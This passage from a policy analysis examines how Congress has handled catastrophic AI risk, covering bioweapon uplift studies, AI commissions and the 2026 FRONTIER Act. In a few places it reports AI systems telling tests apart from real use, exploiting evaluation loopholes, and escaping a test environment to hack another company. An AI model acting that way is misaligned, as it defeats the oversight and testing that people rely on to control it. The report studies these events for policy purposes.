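| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough for a real attack.

With so few teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with no real background in biology or language models came last and third from last, even though both had a model. A third extra team, skilled at getting around safeguards, scored highest with 5.24. The researchers attributed this to its members' close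 reading of scientific papers, but its plan also skipped the group review that lowered the other teams' scores.

The House members cited the study in their discussion of open models, but it is poor evidence about them. Model A refused many questions, so its users went back to Google. The result therefore partly measures the developer's safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

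Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2024 that such findings "should not be considered conclusive". Planning an attack is only part of carrying one out. Walsh had similar doubts about an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4 gave people "at most a mild uplift" in finding the information they would need. That effect would have been statistically significant without a correction that some critics thought inappropriate. Mouton and colleagues had tested models from the summer of 2023 without measuring how far those models were from being useful to an attacker, and they recommended monitoring later ones.

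### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 several AI companies could no longer rule out that their own models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that multiple developers released models with extra safeguards because tests before release had not excluded this risk. Anthropic, for example, activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*.

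"We can't rule it out" is a much lower bar than the "clear, demonstrable risk" that the House members required. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies were adding safeguards to products they still sold, while the House members were considering whether to restrict the publication of open models. Still, people with access to the test results thought precautions were worthwhile before anyone had demonstrated harm.

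Some researchers think the danger came earlier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate (*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND). All three were available before the House report came out, and one, Llama 3.1 405B, was an open model.

Brent and McKelvey also doubt that practical skill is as large a barrier as many people assume. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Still, accurate instructions in a conversation don't show how much better a beginner would do in a laboratory with a model than with the internet.

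Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Half of the participants had only the internet. The other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

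| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

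Supporters of the House report can fairly cite this trial. Its AI models were two years newer than those in the RAND experiment and had their safeguards off, yet they did not help more beginners finish the work. But so few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a doubling of the success rate. The faster early progress with AI could also matter to someone who has more than eight weeks, and AI models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025.

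The evidence on physical barriers, which the House members relied on, is also mixed. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much the barriers still hold back people who want these weapons. EA Crux Project describes Microsoft research in which AI-designed variants of toxins evaded most commercial DNA screening until developers patched it. Since patches were possible, there is reason to keep improving the screening, but not to rely on it alone.

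### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do little good or cause harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Evidence from biology experiments can be slow to arrive. In December 2024, the House members cited work on models from the summer of 2023. Hong and colleagues published their results about half a year after the last session, which is quick for a trial of that size, but companies had released newer models by then.

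Better funding would help but might not be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Reassuring test results could therefore become less reliable as systems become more capable.

Some policies lose less than others if legislators misjudge the risk:

| Policy | If the risk is small | If the risk is large |
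|---|---|---|
| Restrict models early | Lost research and products, and a law that is hard to repeal | Less harm, if the rules fit the danger |
| Wait for proof of harm | Little lost | Possibly a disaster before any rule exists |
| Require tests and incident reports early | Moderate costs for developers | Earlier warning, and officials who know the systems |

Early testing looks like the best of these choices under uncertainty, but Congress could still require tests that measure the wrong abilities. Testing would also need thresholds set in advance, as the Commerce Department's agency recommended. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models improve, but most such measures are voluntary, so a company can weaken its own when a competitor gets ahead.

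### The reports in hindsight

Given the evidence available in 2024, the House members were reasonable not to recommend restricting open models over the risk of biological weapons. The best-known experiments had found little or no effect, and open models had obvious benefits. The members were less justified in asking for so little to improve that evidence, because the experiments' limits were already public.

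The senators had a better excuse for leaving out a duty to test and report, because President Biden's executive order still required some reporting when they published. By the time the House report appeared, Donald Trump had won the election after promising to revoke that order.

A year later, the House members' silence on loss of control had not obviously done harm. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

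The assumption that AI adds little to the danger of biological weapons looks more doubtful than it did in 2024, though nobody has refuted it. Legislators who want a clear demonstration of the risk could still argue that the 2026 trial did not provide one. But there is more reason to think precautions are justified, because several developers have concluded that the risk from their own products warrants them.

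Cyberattacks are the risk that has developed the most since the reports, though neither group of legislators treated them as a central danger of powerful models. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and attackers with links to governments are using general-purpose AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and as of that review it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

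## Commissions whose recommendations became law, and the proposals for a new one

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which finished its work in 2021, has had more success with Congress on AI than any other outside body. The House task force says it made 543 recommendations and that Congress implemented more than 100 of the legislative ones. Many of the 543 were for the president or agencies, so Congress accepted a larger share of the recommendations addressed to it than the totals suggest. The count is still a rough measure, because it gives a new reporting line in the Pentagon the same weight as a new research program.

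### How NSCAI got its advice into law

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had introduced a bill in March 2018 to create it, so the commission had an ally from the start on one of the two committees that write the annual NDAA.

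Members of Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the group, and VentureBeat noted that other members came from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

The commissioners' most useful decision was probably to publish in installments. They began work in the spring of 2019, and by October 2020 they had issued an initial report, two interim reports and two quarterly memorandums. NSCAI's *Final Report* explains that AI was changing too quickly for them to save everything for the end. Installments also suited the NDAA, which Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal 2021 already contained several of the commission's recommendations when it became law over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report.

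The final report supplied much of the text that committees would otherwise have had to draft. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* lists draft legislative language, a table of funding recommendations and "Blueprints for Action", which set out the steps that particular departments should take. Committee lawyers would still revise the language, but a member who liked a proposal already had text to put into a bill. The commissioners also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

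After delivering the report, the commissioners stayed on to promote it. Their executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said they would focus on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The House task force, by contrast, ended when it submitted its report.

The commission had no sitting legislators, whereas the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 act to study cyberattacks, had four who could introduce its proposals themselves. The fiscal 2021 NDAA created the office of National Cyber Director, which the Solarium Commission had recommended. Angus King, who co-chaired that commission, was later one of the four senators behind the framework on extreme AI risks. That framework had no commission staff behind it and was never included in an NDAA.

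NSCAI was also unusually open for a national security commission. It held five public sessions and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment. This openness was not entirely voluntary, because the Electronic Privacy Information Center had sued it for access and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the law on open advisory committees applied to it.

### One recommendation, from report to statute

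The commissioners thought the Pentagon was adopting new technology too slowly, partly because nobody senior enough was in charge. They proposed a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology, chaired jointly by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the principal deputy director of national intelligence.

A weaker version of the idea became law as section 236 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. Congress allowed but did not require the secretary of defense to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, and it did not make the intelligence official a chair. Two months later the commissioners again asked for the version with three chairs. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they also proposed a risk-related task for the committee, advising on how technical changes in autonomous weapons affect policy.

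This recommendation was very easy to enact. It cost little, named the officials involved, fell entirely within the armed services committees' authority, and required nothing of companies. Congress still made the recommended duty optional.

Legislators later used the same device for advanced AI, this time with deadlines. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarizes a provision that told the secretary of defense to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. Its members must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading, analyze the risks and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The subject is very close to that of the Senate roadmap's passage on AGI, but this provision requires a specific body to study it by a set date.

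Expensive recommendations got only partway through the same process. NSCAI wanted a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, and in the fiscal 2021 NDAA Congress created a task force to plan one. The task force reported in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later. In May 2024, the four senators were still asking their colleagues to authorize and fund the full version.

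### What kind of advice the defense bill favors

The annual defense bill, the NDAA, remains the main route for federal AI legislation. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has been in that bill. The 1,259-page act that became law in December 2025 has a title on AI and other emerging technologies.

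Relying on the annual defense bill favors some subjects over others. The armed services committees can reorganize the Pentagon, change how it hires and buys, and order its officials to write reports. Other committees have jurisdiction over duties on companies that sell chatbots to the public, and their chairs can object to including such duties in a defense bill. Recommendations about the government's own conduct can therefore go into a bill that comes up every year, while those about private developers usually need a separate bill.

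The commissioners mostly gave the first kind of advice. Judging by its table of contents, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* devotes 53 pages to training and recruiting AI talent, 47 to protecting American technology, and 23 to applying AI to national security missions. Schmidt summed up the final report as a call for "more money, more talent, stronger leadership", which few members of Congress who worried about China would have opposed.

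Several commissioners also worked for companies that sold computing services to the government and would gain from a larger AI budget. That does not make the advice wrong, since the Pentagon was short of people who understood AI. But this group was unlikely to propose strict duties for AI developers.

Congress did not enact every proposal about talent, either. The commissioners recommended a Digital Service Academy, a new university to train technologists for government, but Congress did not create it in the NDAAs that followed. The academy would have needed a campus, a faculty and annual funding, far more than a steering committee requires.

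### What NSCAI wrote about extreme risks

The commissioners did not expect AGI soon. A January 2021 draft of NSCAI's report described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but also urged the country to keep working toward more general systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, from the final report, describes the AI of the time as narrow, strong at particular tasks but with little common sense. On that view, loss of control was not an urgent subject for legislation.

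The commissioners took biological threats more seriously. The draft predicted that AI would "help create precisely engineered biological agents" and listed such agents alongside cyberattacks and disinformation as tools for America's adversaries. It focused more on hostile states and groups than on the safety of commercial products, as did the Senate roadmap three years later.

The commissioners' fullest treatment of catastrophe concerned war. They feared that autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis before people had time to stop it, and they made five recommendations:

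- state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same;
- discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries;
- develop standards with allies for testing and using autonomous weapons;
- look for technical ways to verify future arms control agreements on AI;
- fund research on keeping such weapons from spreading.

Only the last is plainly a request for money. The others are directed mainly at the president, diplomats and defense officials. This is also the only one of the report's sixteen chapters without a blueprint in the list of appendices, so the commissioners gave Congress less to enact on this subject than on talent or research.

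Some of the advice became policy anyway. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop in decisions to use nuclear weapons, President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control those decisions, and the fiscal 2025 NDAA added a similar statement of policy. In 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries endorsed. The recommended talks made less progress. The United States broke off its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and American and Chinese officials did not hold their first formal meeting on AI until May 2024. The research on verification, which a binding agreement would need, has had no comparably visible result.

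The risk recommendations depended on different people from the recommendations that passed. An official could adopt the nuclear statement without waiting for Congress, and the commissioners were asking only for a public commitment to what was already American policy. They had no equally simple request to make about commercial AI.

Critics thought the commissioners had made the risk of war worse. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* points out that the commissioners warned of escalation but ruled out a binding international ban on autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told reporters that the commissioners' focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races" (Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). The commissioners replied that a ban would be hard to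 enforce and against American interests. The nuclear recommendation is compatible with both positions, which may be why it got furthest.

### The commission that wanted a race to AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 as a standing body to report every year on the security implications of trade with China. The commission published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

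The AGI they had in mind would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", MeriTalk reported. To build it, they wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the project's supplies.

This was less than four years after the NSCAI draft had put such systems decades away, and a month before the House task force published its report, which made no recommendation on AI escaping human control.

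The proposal is bold but not much easier to enact than the roadmap's. It names Congress and the Pentagon but includes no sum, date or safety condition. The lack of a safety condition matters most for catastrophic risk. A government project might protect a dangerous model from theft better than a company could, but officials who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut testing short. Neither of the next two NDAAs created the program.

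### The biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology delivered its final report on 8 April 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* says the commissioners examined how AI and biotechnology are converging and warned that the United States was falling behind in funding, federal strategy and talent.

The NSCEB's main request is for at least $15 billion over five years to draw private capital into the biotech industry. It warned that less could hold back innovation, according to Bio.News' *NCSEB report urges support in U.S. biotech competitiveness*. The July edition (NSCEB, 2026) includes a five-year funding table for the recommendations, but none of the Senate roadmap's spending priorities on AI-enabled weapons has its own figure.

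This commission also included legislators. Its chair was Todd Young, one of the four senators who wrote the Senate roadmap. Within days of the report, he and another commissioner, the California Democrat Alex Padilla, introduced a bill for a national biotechnology coordination office. Young helped write both documents, so the difference in how easy they are to act on is probably due more to the staff, time and mandate each had than to his preferences.

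A specialist commission was a sensible place to work out the controls on biological materials that the House task force had left for later. But the commissioners, like NSCAI's, were mainly concerned with winning a competition, and expanding the biotechnology industry does not necessarily make it safer.

### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were building systems they would be unable to control. Within days, members of both parties were announcing plans. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes proposals for a special session of Congress and a new regulatory agency. Several people wanted Congress to begin by creating a new body of its own.

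| Who proposed it | Body | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Zoë Baird | Bipartisan commission of legislators and outsiders | Define the government's role and propose rules |
| Center for American Progress | Joint select committee of both chambers | Address the danger of automated AI research |
| Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, House Democrats | House select committee | Focus on AI |
| Ben Ray Luján and Ruben Gallego, Senate Democrats | Bipartisan Senate select committee | Coordinate AI work across committees |

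A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular purpose, and the resolution that creates it defines its powers. Some select committees can write bills, while others, such as the House committee on competition with China, can only investigate and recommend. A select committee that could not write bills would have much the same weakness as the 2024 groups, though it could hold public hearings and might have subpoena power.

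**Baird's commission.** Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, made the most detailed proposal. Baird had advised the commerce secretary on technology and earlier ran the Markle Foundation, which studies technology and security. Congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and public interest representatives would all sit on the commission. They would have six months to produce an initial report on four questions:

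- What should the federal government do about AI, and what capabilities does it need?
- What are developers and deployers responsible for, and how should the government enforce it?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird's proposed commission would have no power to make rules. Its influence would come from agreement among its members and from the legislators who took part. Baird also wanted some steps taken immediately, such as placing independent reviewers inside AI companies and conducting a government safety review. By early December 2026, Congress had not created the commission.

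**The joint select committee.** The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that automated AI research is a significant and time-sensitive threat to the world. In such research, AI systems do the work that produces the next, more capable AI systems. If this speeds up development, legislators and testers would have less time to notice a dangerous capability, which makes it an unusually good subject for a committee with a short deadline.

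A joint committee could save time because members of both chambers would hear the same evidence and could agree on one text. But both chambers would have to vote to create it and to give it any special powers. Congress did that in 2011 for a joint select committee on the federal deficit. Both chambers had promised to vote on the committee's bill without amendments, but its twelve members failed to agree on one in the roughly three months they had. A deadline and a guaranteed vote are therefore not enough when members disagree about the substance, and no proposal for AI is likely to get stronger procedural help.

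Lieu, who co-chaired the 2024 task force, and Foster, an Illinois physicist, met Hakeem Jeffries to discuss creating a select committee on AI if Democrats win control of the House. The committee could not begin before the new Congress meets in January 2027. House Democrats already have a party commission on AI, which Jeffries launched in December 2025, but it has no Republican members and cannot handle bills. Its leaders rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft in June 2026.

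In the Senate, Gallego asked party leaders on 9 September for a committee that would start with the next Congress. Luján followed on 24 September with a letter to the majority leader, John Thune, and to Chuck Schumer. In *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), the senator says the committee would hold hearings and develop recommendations but "complement, not displace" the existing committees. Luján argues that task forces and working groups have taught legislators about AI without giving them lasting expertise. The letter did not specify the committee's membership or precise authority, the details existing chairs would care about most.

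Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment rather than rely on temporary commissions. Congress closed the office, its technical staff, in 1995 under House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Permanent experts could help with every AI bill, and nobody would have to create a commission each time the technology changed. But hiring them would take time, and their advice wouldn't force anyone to make a decision.

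### Would another body cause more delay?

Congress has already had a commission, a series of forums and a task force on AI, so skeptics can reasonably ask what another would learn. The Journal's reporters wrote that earlier working groups and committees produced little beyond "basic proposals and road maps". The Center for American Progress made a similar criticism when the Senate roadmap came out. Its president, Patrick Gaspard, called for a federal privacy law in *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*. A new study would also give undecided members a respectable reason to put off a vote.

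Baird replies that a commission can work quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Markle Foundation convened a task force, which produced an intelligence-sharing plan within six months. Agencies began using the plan, and the official 9/11 Commission later adopted much of the same advice. Congress passed a major intelligence reform law in December 2004, five months after that commission reported.

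The precedent is encouraging but not very close. Nearly 3,000 people had died, and hardly anyone in Congress disputed that the agencies had failed. Baird's other example seems discouraging. In the 1990s, a commission urged the intelligence agencies to focus on threats such as terrorism, years before the attacks, but they happened anyway. Good advice before a disaster can have much less effect than similar advice after one, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe through a commission.

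NSCAI is a more relevant guide to speed. Its commissioners started work about seven months after Congress created the commission, published an initial report within a few months, and took about 30 months in all. If Congress created Baird's commission in January 2027 and its members were equally slow to start, a report due six months after they started would arrive in early 2028. Baird hoped a new Congress would be ready to act by the spring of 2027. For the report to arrive anywhere near then, the law would need to set a deadline for appointing members as well as one for the report.

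At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task AI can handle would roughly triple in six months and, if the trend lasted, grow more than two hundredfold in 30 months. A commission on NSCAI's full timetable would be advising on a later generation of systems than the one it had studied, so publishing in installments matters even more now than it did in 2019.

Whether a commission would help also depends on what is holding up a law. Its members could work out how to test for a dangerous capability, or what a company should report about automated research. They are less likely to settle whether federal rules should override state ones, because the parties disagree about who should have power. If a usable bill already exists, a committee can mark it up without waiting for a commission.

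The best case is therefore for a narrow commission, with members chosen within weeks, a few technical questions to answer, and draft text that has a sponsor on the relevant committee. It would also need to finish its work by about May, when the armed services committees usually begin writing the year's defense bill. A commission asked to reconsider all of AI policy would probably repeat much of what Congress heard in 2023 and 2024.

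## From report to federal bill

A bill can resemble an earlier report without having been influenced by it. Advice such as "test the most powerful models before release" was common among researchers, companies and state legislators in 2024, so a member of Congress could have heard it from many other sources. Better evidence of influence would be a sponsor who credits the report, shared wording, or people who helped write both.

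Even this evidence can mislead, because sponsors like to credit bipartisan work, drafting staff copy text from other bills, and people who signed a report may have held the same views before they joined the group. The case is much stronger when two kinds of evidence agree. Only one link between the 2024 reports and the federal bills of 2026 meets that standard reasonably well, and that link is Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force.

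### From the House report to the June 2026 draft

Obernolte was interested in AI before the task force and might well have written an AI bill without the 2024 report. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that he has a master's degree from UCLA, where he studied AI, and left to run a video game company. According to the article, he also pushed "hard, if unsuccessfully" for a federal framework for several years.

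In that report, Obernolte and the other members supported voluntary technical standards and more research on evaluation. In January 2026 Obernolte announced a plan to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law. Officials set up CAISI and later officials could close it, but a statute would make that harder.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, included this plan. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries. CAISI's guidelines would still be voluntary. MeriTalk reported that the plan built on the task force's recommendations. A reporter's description is weaker evidence than a sponsor's statement, but the link is probably real because Obernolte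 led both efforts and both relied on voluntary standards.

The summary cites the task force by name in only one entry, Section 201. That section, which is unrelated to dangerous models, requires the National Science Foundation to support a corps of science teachers and a computer science program, "consistent with recommendations of the House AI Task Force".

The draft also shares several proposals with the Senate roadmap: a GAO study of federal laws that affect AI innovation, the national pool of computing power and data for researchers, prize competitions, and better statistics on AI and jobs. However, the four senators had mostly pointed to bills that other members had already written, so Obernolte and Trahan could have taken the proposals directly from those bills.

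The 2024 reports therefore seem to have most influenced the parts of the draft least related to catastrophe. Title I contained the duties on developers, which neither report had proposed. Hendrix notes that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper think those provisions draw on state laws.

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). This was the same problem that had led both chambers to set up special groups. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July (Saxena is inconsistent about whether that was all 11), but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

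### How the FRONTIER Act works

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee, so even the narrower bill must get through two committees.

The bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

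| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a risk framework, hire an auditor every year, and register with the government |
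| Very large | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

In *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy estimates that about five companies are in the top tier. The June draft had used only revenue to decide which companies had the heavier duties, so a company with rich investors and no sales could have trained a frontier model without taking on those duties.

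The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds for casualties and property damage as California's 2025 law. The model must also contribute materially to the harm in one of three ways: by giving help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

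A large developer would have to write a risk framework explaining which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects its model from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company would choose its thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would have to follow the framework or pay up to $1 million per violation per day. It could weaken the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days.

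An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. For the largest companies, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also assess whether the framework itself was adequate, and report at least every six months. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its review would include models the company uses only internally.

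The verifiers would apply an unusual standard, under which risk reduction is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A model that is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected harm is $1 billion. If the chance were 3 in 100, the expected harm would be $30 billion and the model would fail. In practice nobody would know the probability to within a factor of thirty, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

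The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that companies with a strong incentive to release a model would be the first to make this judgment. The verifiers are meant to correct for that, but the developer hires them. The bill would bar verifiers from having conflicts of interest and require GAO to report every year on whether they were independent. It would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove willful misconduct, so their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their license.

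**Incident reports.** Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", compared with 15 days in the June draft. The term covers stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control (even if nobody gets hurt), and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Parshall thinks "loss of control" would include any escape from a test environment, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, and a company's lawyers might read it more narrowly.

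**The power to suspend a model.** The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A verifier who finds such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
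2. The secretary can issue a provisional order, which lasts 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

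Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime. No other part of the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

This was the bill's biggest addition to the June draft. But Parshall points out that only the verifiers would have to warn the secretary, and they would watch only the top five or so companies. The under secretary would receive incident reports from everyone else but would have no power to demand documents or question witnesses. The bill also left out the June draft's whistleblower protections and provided no money for the new office.

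Another weakness is the 10²⁶ threshold, which the under secretary could raise but not lower. The customer service model in the earlier example would be exempt, even though it could help a beginner make a virus. The bill's duties depend mostly on computing power and company size, although Saxena writes that they depend on what a system can do. Capability matters only once a developer is covered, so the bill is only partly the capability-based regime that the senators wanted in 2024.

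The bill would also take a while to start working. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the under secretary's rules would be due at the end of June, and large developers would need frameworks by January 2028. The largest companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one got its license, which probably means mid-2028, and the first assessment could take another six months.

### How far the bill went beyond the 2024 report

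| Subject | House report, December 2024 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | None | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| Evaluation | Research and voluntary standards | Licensed verifiers with access to company records |
| Grounds for restricting a model | "Clear, demonstrable risk" | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| CBRN weapons | Six committees to examine the threat | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
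| Loss of control | No recommendation | Part of the same definition, and a reportable incident |
| Open models | Continue to monitor | Publishing weights can require a new risk assessment and report |
| Regulator | Existing agencies, each in its own field | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Deadlines | None | 180 days for the main rules, a year for the first frameworks |

The House members' idea of marginal risk survived in the bill, which excludes information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from using last year's models as the baseline. The 2024 report had not specified a baseline.

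Obernolte and the task force had also wanted each field's existing regulator to handle AI. The FRONTIER Act keeps that arrangement for fields such as medicine and banking, and adds a regulator for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one field. The members had allowed for this in 2024 when they wrote that some risks were "truly new". Obernolte did not quite reverse the report's principles, but they offer little basis for the bill's $10 million daily fine.

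### What else could explain the change

None of the six sponsors mentioned the 2024 report when they introduced the bill. Their statements in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) discuss advancing technology, clear rules for business, competition with other countries and the risk of a patchwork of state laws. Several causes other than the report could explain the bill, and the order of events helps to distinguish them.

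| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Obernolte announces the plan to write CAISI into law |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities |
| 4 June | Great American AI Act draft |
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act |
| 12 to 14 September | AI company leaders call for a slowdown, and President Trump rejects the idea |
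| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers in the midterm elections |
| 19 November to 4 December | New and revised frontier AI bills |

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the AI policy debate to April. Trump administration officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, but they stopped after Mythos. This could help explain why the June draft included binding duties when Obernolte's January plan, as far as it was public, concerned only a testing center. Preemption probably mattered too, because a Republican who wanted to override state safety laws needed to offer Democrats something in their place.

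In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The power to suspend models, which appeared between the June draft and the July bill, probably did not come from this incident. The sponsors' summary, whose file name is dated 21 July, already describes the whole procedure, so the drafters would have had at most about a week after Hugging Face's report to devise provisional orders, hearings and court review. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, attributes the revisions to seven weeks of comments. Bullock, who thought the June draft would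 do more harm than good because of its preemption clause, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The incident may have hastened a detail or two, but it probably did more to get the bill noticed.

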